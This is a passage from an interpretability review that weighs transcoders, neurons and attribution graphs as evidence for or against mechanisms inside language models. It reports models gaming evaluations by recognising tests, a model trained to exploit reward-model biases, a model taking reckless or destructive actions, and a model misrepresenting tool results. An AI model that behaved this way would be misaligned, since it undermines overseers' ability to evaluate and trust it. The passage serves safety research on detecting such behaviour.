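| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (smaller transcoder) | 39.4% | 64.9% |

Neuron features are active far more often than other features, so even a few of them can account for most of the activity. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, where the share was about 38%. In early layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes.

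When a graph node is a neuron feature, the analyst can identify a part of the original model that does much the same thing. Other researchers had already traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

It is less clear what the other features correspond to. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone matched that figure, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons, without any correction, worked as well as the full transcoder or better.

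This measure favours neurons to some extent. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms almost by construction. If Olah is right that some of the Jacobian reflects interference between unrelated concepts, a useful feature might also match the Jacobian poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only derivatives and didn't test how the two respond to interventions.

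They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred. Increasing the transcoder's size from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 recurring features, so larger transcoders of this type may not reveal many more stable features.

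But the paper's statement that only neuron features recur is too strong. In the transcoders with a million features, slightly more than half of the recurring features were not neuron features. The researchers also acknowledge a substantial number of recurring features that are not neuron features in transcoders that use JumpReLU. A feature that fails to recur may still be meaningful, because two training runs may divide the same concept in different ways. But if a claim about the original model rests on one feature that isn't a neuron feature, it would be wise to check that a second transcoder has a similar feature.

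Part of the instability comes from training choices. In transcoders that allow a fixed number of active features, the features that didn't copy neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved much further. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature from a neuron's direction, 92% of features still read a direction with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's after training, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also reached the same loss faster. An analyst could therefore use a transcoder whose features stay close to the model's own neurons.

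### Where transcoders still do better

A standard test checks whether a single unit can detect a concept, such as the sentiment or language of a text. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better than the transcoder's features on 70 of the 113 tasks, worse on 18 and equally well on 25.

Transcoder features were much better than neurons at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit that best detected it and checked whether the passage that activated that unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the pair for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and none of the chosen neurons. The advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for one transcoder, 2.6% for a plainer version and 0.6% for neurons.

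Transcoders can also give cleaner descriptions of a concept that several neurons share. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the graph included three neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. Transcoder features at the same layer combined two to four neurons to represent "red" alone. More generally, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were harder.

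The best transcoders, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also had higher replacement scores than neurons over 30 prompts at the sparsity analysts normally use, 10 to 100 active units. Transcoders with a fixed number of active features did not score higher than neurons. So a good transcoder may leave less influence in the error nodes of a graph that a person can read, even though corrected neurons reproduce the model's predictions better.

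These results come from models of 1 to 27 billion parameters that hadn't been trained as chat assistants, and mostly from English text. The researchers measured interpretability with automated tests instead of asking people.

### How few neurons a model needs

Much of the renewed interest in neurons comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

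In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or "experts". When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. These are good results, but random text is an easy comparison, and distinguishing a harmful request from a history question about violence would be harder. The study also found that some neurons really are polysemantic.

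*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on 28 November, questioned how well the sparsity result applies to other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left untouched an expert that processes every token in the model it tested. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's figures.

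A graph with 286,000 neurons per token would be unreadable. Analysts can prune it to the neurons that influence one output, but the neurons they remove become part of the error. Keeping 64 neurons per layer in the largest Gemma 3 model would leave about 4,000 per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend something close to this, but they applied a lower standard. They asked whether corrected neurons reproduce the model's predictions better than transcoders do, and transcoders change those predictions considerably.

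Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published on 23 November, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts, one about who wrote the Gospel of John and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the passages that activate it, but it promotes the same word each time.

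In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts. A short list of neurons may therefore be readable but still leave out much of what supports an answer.

The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, a tool that uses averaged Jacobians to show which concepts a vector represents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that very noisy values from some token positions corrupt this average, and described an improved version.

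Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons in the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neither use requires an attribution graph, so the results provide little evidence about whether a graph of neurons would trace a refusal correctly.

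### Changed priorities at the laboratories

While some researchers were looking for better units, two of the largest interpretability teams were moving away from trying to explain models fully. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team would focus on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe and would measure progress on concrete tasks.

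One reason the team gave is that sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a significant approximation error "which shows no signs of going away". They had spent much of 2024 trying to improve the trade-off between error and sparsity, and found it hard to say what a lower but still non-zero error would let anyone do.

They also point to cases where a simpler method was enough. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it recognised it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a direction, called a steering vector, from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

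The DeepMind team recommends that researchers who already have trained cross-layer transcoders treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. The team did not conclude that more ambitious work is useless or should stop.

Anthropic, where researchers developed the graphs, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that only read text may miss more. The team also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

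Those needs would be urgent even if attribution graphs worked perfectly, so the change in priorities is weak evidence about the method, though it suggests that experienced researchers expect faster progress from other work. DeepMind's complaint about approximation error is more relevant, because attribution graphs have the same technical problem. But it doesn't show that a particular graph is wrong, or that the mechanisms researchers have confirmed by intervention are absent.

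A laboratory's interest in a method is no better evidence that it works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

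## Claims that a mechanism is present and claims that none is

Whichever units an analyst chooses, an attribution graph is much better evidence that a mechanism is present than that one is absent. To show that a model planned a rhyme, the analyst needs one path through the graph and an intervention in the original model that confirms the path's effect. Such a claim can be true even if error nodes supply most of the influence on the output. To rule out planning, the analyst has to show that everything the graph leaves unexplained, including error nodes, attention patterns and inactive features, is either too weak to have produced the effect or unable to contain the mechanism.

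An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer thinks a mechanism is as likely to be present as absent. If it is present, the analyst finds and confirms it with probability $d$, the detection rate. If it is absent, the analyst still "confirms" it 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mechanism is present after the analyst finds nothing is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d) + 0.5 \times 0.99}$$

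A similar calculation gives the probability after a confirmed finding.

| Detection rate | Probability that the mechanism is present after a confirmed finding | Probability that it is present after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96% | 43% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

A method that detects only a quarter of mechanisms therefore gives good evidence that a mechanism is present when it finds one, but very weak evidence that none is present when it doesn't. The high figures for confirmed findings depend on careful testing. If the analyst tries many layers and intervention strengths until one works, and false confirmations rise to 10%, the 96% falls to 71%.

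Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. That figure counts prompts that taught them something, not known mechanisms that they managed to find, so it isn't a detection rate. But they do treat negative results as weak evidence, writing that in a formal safety case, failing to find a problem would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

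### What the rhyme interventions established

A rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a good example of a well-supported claim that a mechanism is present. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to show improvisation, with the model combining rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

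Hanna and Ameisen later proposed two conditions for calling this planning. A representation of the future word has to cause the model to write both that word and a context that leads up to it. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this isn't planning in their sense.

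Haiku met both conditions on the carrot prompt. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit", and the words in the middle changed too. They also tried to make the model end the line with "green", using a feature from another poem, but this worked only when they intervened at the line break.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. Few of those lines would otherwise have ended in either word, so the effect is large. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

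The 70% figure measures what these features can do when researchers activate them, not how often the model plans without intervention. The interventions also don't explain how attention carries the plan from the line break to a word several tokens later. These gaps limit how far the finding extends, but they don't undermine the claim that the model planned this line.

### Mechanisms with a small share of the influence

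A mechanism can change the output even if it accounts for only a small share of the influence in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

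The graph had a weak path to this answer from features for reward-model biases, and stronger paths from other recipe features, such as those for herbs. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the model answered "vegetables" instead.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when Qwen-3 models had to choose between "a" and "an". Features for the planned noun did not account for a large share of the influence on the output. The researchers think much of the rest came from features that promote articles in general. Even so, the models became worse at choosing "an" when the researchers switched off the noun features.

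A mechanism hidden in error nodes could also decide the model's answer, since a small contribution can be enough when two answers have similar scores. A replacement score of 0.9 leaves 10% of the influence unexplained, and that 10% may include the deciding step.

### Planning in smaller models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also makes claims of absence, and the strongest doesn't depend on a graph. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To produce "an" here, a model has to anticipate "accountant". The correct article was "an" for 105 of the sentences, but the two smallest models always produced "a". Their choice of article therefore can't have depended on the noun, whatever their error nodes contain.

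Even the small models named the intended noun fairly often when the researchers supplied the correct article, so they probably didn't fail because they didn't know the nouns. In a similar task about counting animals, they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". They could work out the answer, but it didn't affect the word before it.

The graphs also support a claim about why the models failed. The smallest models seldom had any features active for the planned noun, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer on the "an" sentences they got wrong than on those they got right. This claim depends on the transcoders, which can miss features that a model has. The researchers acknowledge this problem in the counting task, where they found features for the number 1 more often than features for higher numbers and could not tell whether the models lacked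 the others or the transcoders had missed them.

In a Spanish version, the models chose between "el" and "la". The researchers found few planning features, and their interventions had little effect. But the models' accuracy on nouns that take "la" rose with model size, to about 60% at best, and the models also got most "el" nouns right. The better models must have had some way of telling the two kinds of noun apart, so finding few planning features is weak evidence that they didn't plan.

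The researchers also conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans a whole line of verse. They suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those for another. The model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features help determine the ending. To test whether the model had also prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word of the altered line and had the model complete it. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than it did when completing the original line.

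However, the researchers' rule for identifying rhyme features missed some of them and deliberately excluded features for single words. A model could therefore have planned a particular word using features that the intervention didn't change. The researchers found a few candidates for such features, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Their conclusion that the results "suggest a lack of strong backward planning" is appropriately limited.

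One of their experiments shows how to look for a missing step without interpreting the error nodes. Chinese uses measure words with nouns, much as English speakers count loaves of bread. In ten Chinese sentences, the graphs had features for the planned noun but often none for the specific measure word that went with it. The researchers replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another, in two ways:

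- They let the rest of the model respond to the change. The largest improvement was to 52% of cases in which the model switched to the expected measure word.
- They froze the other features, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. The effect was about half as large.

Much of the effect therefore passed through later MLP layers. The transcoders may have missed features for specific measure words in those layers. The test can't identify such features, and ten sentences are a small sample. An analyst could still use the same comparison wherever a graph seems to skip a step.

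### Extracting facts at 0.6 billion parameters

A second study, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger claim that a mechanism is absent, on weaker evidence. It traces how Qwen-3 models operate an AI agent's memory, which stores facts from conversations for later use. In the Write step, the model extracts facts. In the Manage step, it decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact. In the Read step, it answers a question from the facts the system retrieves.

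For each step, the researchers drew 200 graphs and found the ten features that recurred most. They then switched these features off on new prompts and measured the change in the probability of the model's top answer. They compared this with the change from switching off random features in the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two changes.

| Model size | Write | Manage | Read |
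|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, the effects for Write and Read were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main text says that these circuits produce "no detectable signal", which it defines as no detectable contribution within the traced MLP computation. An appendix makes the stronger claim that poor decomposition cannot explain "the absence of extractive circuits", citing the replacement model's choice of the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts.

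But the small model must have some mechanism for extracting facts, because the researchers traced only prompts it had handled correctly, and in the full system it recalled 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions. Why the test didn't find this mechanism is an open question.

The 98.7% figure is little help in answering that. It comes from 150 prompts, and the two models disagreed on two of them. The prompts end at points where the choice of next token may be narrow, such as the four possible decisions in the Manage step. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues got 50% agreement on prompts they had filtered to exclude easy continuations. It is also unclear from the description of the check whether the software added the error terms back. If it did, a near-perfect match would be automatic.

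Even true agreement would show only that the whole transcoder reproduces the output. The test switched off just ten features, and the extraction might be spread over hundreds. Mao and colleagues found signs of this in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the Write effect rose from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred. They don't report this comparison for the smallest model, whose recurring features were scattered over ten layers.

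A broader test does count against this explanation. In the full system, the researchers switched off the Write and Read features that accounted for 80% of the attribution. The smallest model's recall barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 90% to 24%. But other results were puzzling. Recall fell only from 84% to 79% in the 4-billion-parameter model, even though that model had the largest effects in the ten-feature test, and recall rose slightly in the largest model.

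Attention may be a better explanation. Write and Read often require copying words from the prompt, which attention heads can do, and the study held attention patterns fixed. The small model might copy facts mainly through attention, while larger models also process them in their MLP layers, but the study didn't test this.

The result also depends on the task's format. The same 0.6-billion-parameter model did show a sizeable Write effect with a different memory system, A-MEM, which requires keywords and tags instead of full sentences. Mao and colleagues therefore limit their claim about which circuits appear first to the original system, mem0.

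Other results address the worry about decomposition better than the 98.7% does. With another transcoder on Gemma-3 4B, the Write effect fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and the Read effect from 0.33 to 0.22. The choice of transcoder clearly matters, but a change of that size could not explain the difference between 0.004 and 0.697. The largest Qwen-3 model had the same type of transcoder as the smallest, and its Write effect was easy to detect. The pattern recurred in Gemma-3, where the 1-billion-parameter model had Write and Read effects of 0.06 and 0.05. The study therefore supports the claim that small models rely less on a few recurring MLP features for these steps, but not the claim that they have no mechanism for the steps.

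### A safe answer with no sign of a test

Suppose a reviewer asks a model for help with an attack and it gives a safe answer. The graph has no feature labelled "this is a test", and 30% of the influence comes from error nodes. The reviewer wants to conclude that the answer didn't depend on the model recognising a test. The graph is compatible with at least six explanations:

- The model did not recognise the test.
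- It recognised the test, but this did not affect the answer.
- Recognition affected the answer through an error node.
- The transcoder had a suitable feature, but the analyst pruned it or gave it another label, such as "formal instructions".
- Recognition changed where the model attended.
- Recognition kept a feature for complying with the request inactive.

Only the first two support the reviewer's conclusion. The 30% figure is relevant only to the third, so even a graph without error nodes would leave the last three unresolved.

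The reviewer also has reason to suspect that the model recognised the test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) and doesn't always say so.

A first step is to locate the errors. If the only sign of a test is a sentence near the end of the prompt, error nodes at earlier positions can't represent it, because information moves only forward through the text. If 18 of the 30 percentage points came from those earlier positions, only 12 would remain to investigate. This doesn't help if the whole prompt looks artificial.

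The reviewer could then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the remaining error vectors whether a prompt looks like a test. The training prompts should differ in as little else as possible, or the probe may learn to detect their topic or style instead. If the probe fails, the errors probably don't contain this information in a form that such a classifier can detect, though they might contain it in another form.

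Even if a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. On Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when they replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of each model's stories switched to that animal.

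To find out whether the errors affect the answer, the reviewer can run the original model with the errors replaced by those from a closely matched prompt that doesn't look like a test. If the model complies with the harmful request, the safe answer depended on something in the original errors. Changing only the part of the errors that the probe responds to would help show whether that something was recognition of a test. If the answer stays safe, the replaced errors probably weren't decisive, although the features might carry the same information.

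A second transcoder might also reveal a feature that the first one lacked. If each misses 30% of such features independently of the other, only 9% will be missing from both. But two transcoders trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same features, so the figure could be close to 30%. The second transcoder should therefore differ in its training data or design, not only in its random starting weights.

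None of these checks deals with all six explanations. A more direct approach is to remove the signs of a test from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also suppress the model's representation of being tested, if they can find one, as in the work that Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes. These methods can detect an effect that passes through attention or an inactive feature, even if no graph shows it.

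### Measuring how often the method misses

Reviewers can estimate the detection rate by planting mechanisms and checking whether analysts find them. For test recognition, researchers could fine-tune copies of the model to refuse harmful requests only when a particular cue suggests a test, then mix these with copies without the mechanism. Analysts who don't know which copies are which would trace the same prompts with the same transcoder, pruning settings and time limit as in the real review. The detection rate is the share of planted mechanisms they find, and the false-confirmation rate is the share of the other copies in which they report one.

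Establishing a high detection rate takes many trials. If analysts find all $n$ planted mechanisms, the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 86% for 20 mechanisms, 95% for 60 and 99% for 300. The chocolate-recommending model counts as one success for attribution graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the biases.

Planted mechanisms may also differ from natural ones. Fine-tuning could produce an unusually strong and simple mechanism, in which case the detection rate would overestimate how often natural mechanisms are detected. It could also be an underestimate, because a transcoder trained before the fine-tuning may have no feature for the new mechanism.

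Mao and colleagues provide one of the few measured accuracy figures for a related task. When the memory agent gave a wrong answer, they switched off 30 features associated with each step in turn, and blamed the step whose features had the largest effect. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this identified the right step in 147 of 193 failures, or 76.2%. A language model that read the agent's records was right 73.1% of the time. (The paper gives 51% for always guessing the most common step, but its own counts imply 41%.)

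Accuracy was only 57.1% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with the 14-billion-parameter one, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to another. The procedure also always assigns the fault to one of the three steps, so it can't show how often an analyst would find nothing when a mechanism is present.

### How system cards word their conclusions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model before release, says that researchers "experimented with" attribution graphs and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. This wording is suitably modest. The card cites safety evaluations in general for its overall verdict that the model is well aligned, and that verdict doesn't rest on a mechanism being absent from a graph.

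The card includes case studies of specific behaviours, such as misrepresenting the results of tools and unexpectedly switching languages. Attribution graphs are well suited to these cases because the behaviour has already happened, so some mechanism must have produced it, and an analyst who finds a candidate can test it. For test recognition, the card has a separate section on inhibiting the model's internal representations, which is a better approach than treating a missing feature as evidence that the mechanism is absent.

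Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 makes a bolder claim. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This is a claim that something is present, so unexplained computation elsewhere in the model doesn't undermine it. But "aware" suggests more than a feature's activity can establish, especially as feature labels are often wrong. It would be more precise to say that representations associated with wrongdoing were active during these actions, and to report whether changing those representations changed the behaviour. The quoted sentence doesn't name the method, so the evidence may not come from attribution graphs.

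*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts go beyond what its methods can support, and that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. The post adds that these problems don't show the model is unsafe. Its criticisms concern the alignment assessment as a whole, but the same objection could be made to a claim, based on a graph, that a mechanism is absent.

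A developer could make such a claim more useful by also reporting the detection rate. For example, a system card might state that analysts found no sign that the safe answers depended on recognising a test, and that the same procedure found 54 of 60 planted test detectors, or 90%. If false confirmations were rare and the planted detectors were about as hard to find as a natural one, a reviewer who had started at even odds could then put the probability of a missed mechanism at about 9%.

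## How science and engineering justify conclusions drawn from surrogate models

Engineers, chemists and statisticians also study stand-ins, called surrogates, to learn about systems that are harder to study directly. Each field has its own way of deciding when a surrogate justifies a conclusion about the real system.

| Field | Surrogate | Real system | What supports a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
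| Calibration of computer models | a simulator with adjustable parameters | a physical process | an explicit error term, and knowledge about that error |
| Reduced-basis methods | a small set of equations | a much larger set | a limit on the error, computed for each new input |
| Chemical regulation | a formula that predicts toxicity from structure | the chemical's effect on living things | a stated range of chemicals for which the formula works |
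| Medical devices | a simulation of a device | the device in a patient | tests in proportion to what depends on the answer |
| Explainable machine learning | a simple model fitted to a complex one | the complex model | disputed |

Most of these methods rely on known equations, inputs that vary smoothly along a few dimensions, or physical knowledge about the error. Researchers who use transcoders mostly have none of these. But they can run the original model on any prompt as often as they like and read every intermediate value exactly, which is impossible when the system being modeled is a patient.

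### A separate term for the simulator's error

Scientists often calibrate a simulator by choosing the parameter values that best fit their observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed a way to do this that allows for the simulator being wrong whatever its parameters. They added a discrepancy term, $\delta$:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + e_i$$

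Here $z_i$ is an observation at input $x_i$, $\eta$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, and $e_i$ is measurement error. The discrepancy corresponds to a transcoder's reconstruction error.

O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. Without friction, the work would be $0.65x$. With friction, it is

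$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

The simulator leaves out friction and predicts $\beta x$. The physical parameter $\beta$ is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if nothing were lost, and its true value is 0.65. A statistician who ignores the discrepancy fits a straight line through the origin. The table gives the resulting estimates of $\beta$, with standard deviations in brackets.

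| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data makes the statistician more confident in a wrong value. With 91 observations at efforts from 2 to 6, the true value is about 17 standard deviations from the estimate.

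Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, included the discrepancy in the statistical model, first as a Gaussian process (a flexible random function) centred on zero. The range of plausible values for $\beta$ became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value, 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data were good, and those at an effort of 1.5 improved with more observations. More observations didn't help predictions at an effort of 6 when all the data came from efforts below 4.

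For any $\beta$, some discrepancy makes the simulator fit perfectly. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work. The simulator predicts 1.30 if $\beta$ is 0.65, which requires a discrepancy of −0.12, and 1.00 if $\beta$ is 0.5, which requires a discrepancy of +0.18. Both combinations give 1.18, so we can't determine which is right from observations of the machine.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan next used knowledge of friction to constrain the discrepancy. They required it to be zero at zero effort, to have a slope of zero there, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The slope of the true curve at zero effort equals $\beta$ plus the slope of the discrepancy, so if the discrepancy's slope is zero there, $\beta$ has to equal the true curve's slope, 0.65. O'Hagan concludes that the better researchers understand the discrepancy, the better their chance of finding the true parameters.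 To extrapolate, they need even better knowledge, because their assumptions have to hold where they have no data. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017), a theoretical follow-up to *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, shows that the method's predictions can converge on the truth even though its parameter estimates may be unreasonable.

A transcoder with error nodes has the same ambiguity, since the errors can make any set of features fit. An analyst who claims that the features are steps in the original model is treating them, like $\beta$, as real quantities rather than just settings that improve the fit. More training data of the same kind may not help, because training on it would still favor a false feature like the one in Olah's absolute-value example. Nobody has a theory of transcoder errors comparable to the knowledge that friction vanishes at low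 effort.

Transcoder users have an advantage in measuring the discrepancy. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides the discrepancy into an internal part, which scientists can study by experimenting on the simulator, and an external part, which they can't study this way. To estimate the internal part, scientists might add a little noise at each step of the simulation, or solve the equations more carefully, and record how far the outputs move at many inputs. Goldstein and colleagues consider a flat allowance, such as 10% everywhere, much better than ignoring the discrepancy, but too crude if an approximation is harmless for some inputs and serious for others.

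Analysts can measure a transcoder's exact error on any prompt they can run, so they don't need to assume that errors are similar on two such prompts. But measuring the errors doesn't show whether the features are real steps in the original model's computation, which is again the question about $\beta$.

### A guaranteed limit on the error

Reduced-basis methods come closest to giving safety reviewers the guarantee they would like, one that covers inputs for which nobody has solved the full model. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (Rozza, Hess et al., 2019) gives the example of heat flowing through a square made of two materials, where the boundary between them can be anywhere from one side to the other. An accurate simulation may have to solve for a very large number of temperatures. Engineers run it for a few positions of the boundary, then approximate the temperatures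 for any other position by a weighted sum of those solutions.

For one position of the boundary, the full problem has the form $A\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of unknown temperatures and $A$ and $\mathbf{f}$ are known. If the approximation is $\mathbf{\hat{u}}$, the engineer can insert it into the equations and calculate how far they are from balancing. This is the residual:

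$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{f} - A\mathbf{\hat{u}} = A(\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}})$$

The engineer can compute the middle expression without knowing $\mathbf{u}$. The last expression shows that the residual is $A$ times the unknown error, $\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}}$.

To get from the residual to the error, the engineer also needs a stability constant, $\alpha$. This is a positive number such that $\mathbf{v}^T A \mathbf{v} \geq \alpha\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$ for every vector $\mathbf{v}$, so $A$ can't shrink a large error to almost nothing. Applying this to the error gives

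$$\alpha\,\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}}\|^2 \;\leq\; (\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}})^T\mathbf{r} \;\leq\; \|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|$$

and dividing by $\alpha\,\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}}\|$ gives the bound:

$$\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{\hat{u}}\| \leq \frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the equation has one unknown, $4u = 8$, and the approximation is 1.9. The residual is $8 - 7.6 = 0.4$. Since $\alpha$ is 4, the error is at most $0.4/4 = 0.1$, which equals the actual error. If the engineer knew only that $\alpha$ was at least 2, the bound would be 0.2, which is valid but looser. In practice, engineers usually work with such a lower limit because finding the exact constant takes a lot of computation, so their bounds can be loose. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) describes the simplest bound on a single output as "very pessimistic"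 and develops a better one.

The guarantee holds even when the new input is unlike earlier ones, because the engineer computes a new residual and a new limit on $\alpha$ for each input. Engineers also use the bound to decide which full solutions to include in the set. They compute it for many candidate inputs, solve the full problem where it is largest, add that solution, and repeat until the bound is within the tolerance for every candidate.

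Developers could adapt this last procedure to train transcoders by searching for prompts with unusually large errors and adding similar text to the training data. They wouldn't need a bound, since they can compute the errors directly.

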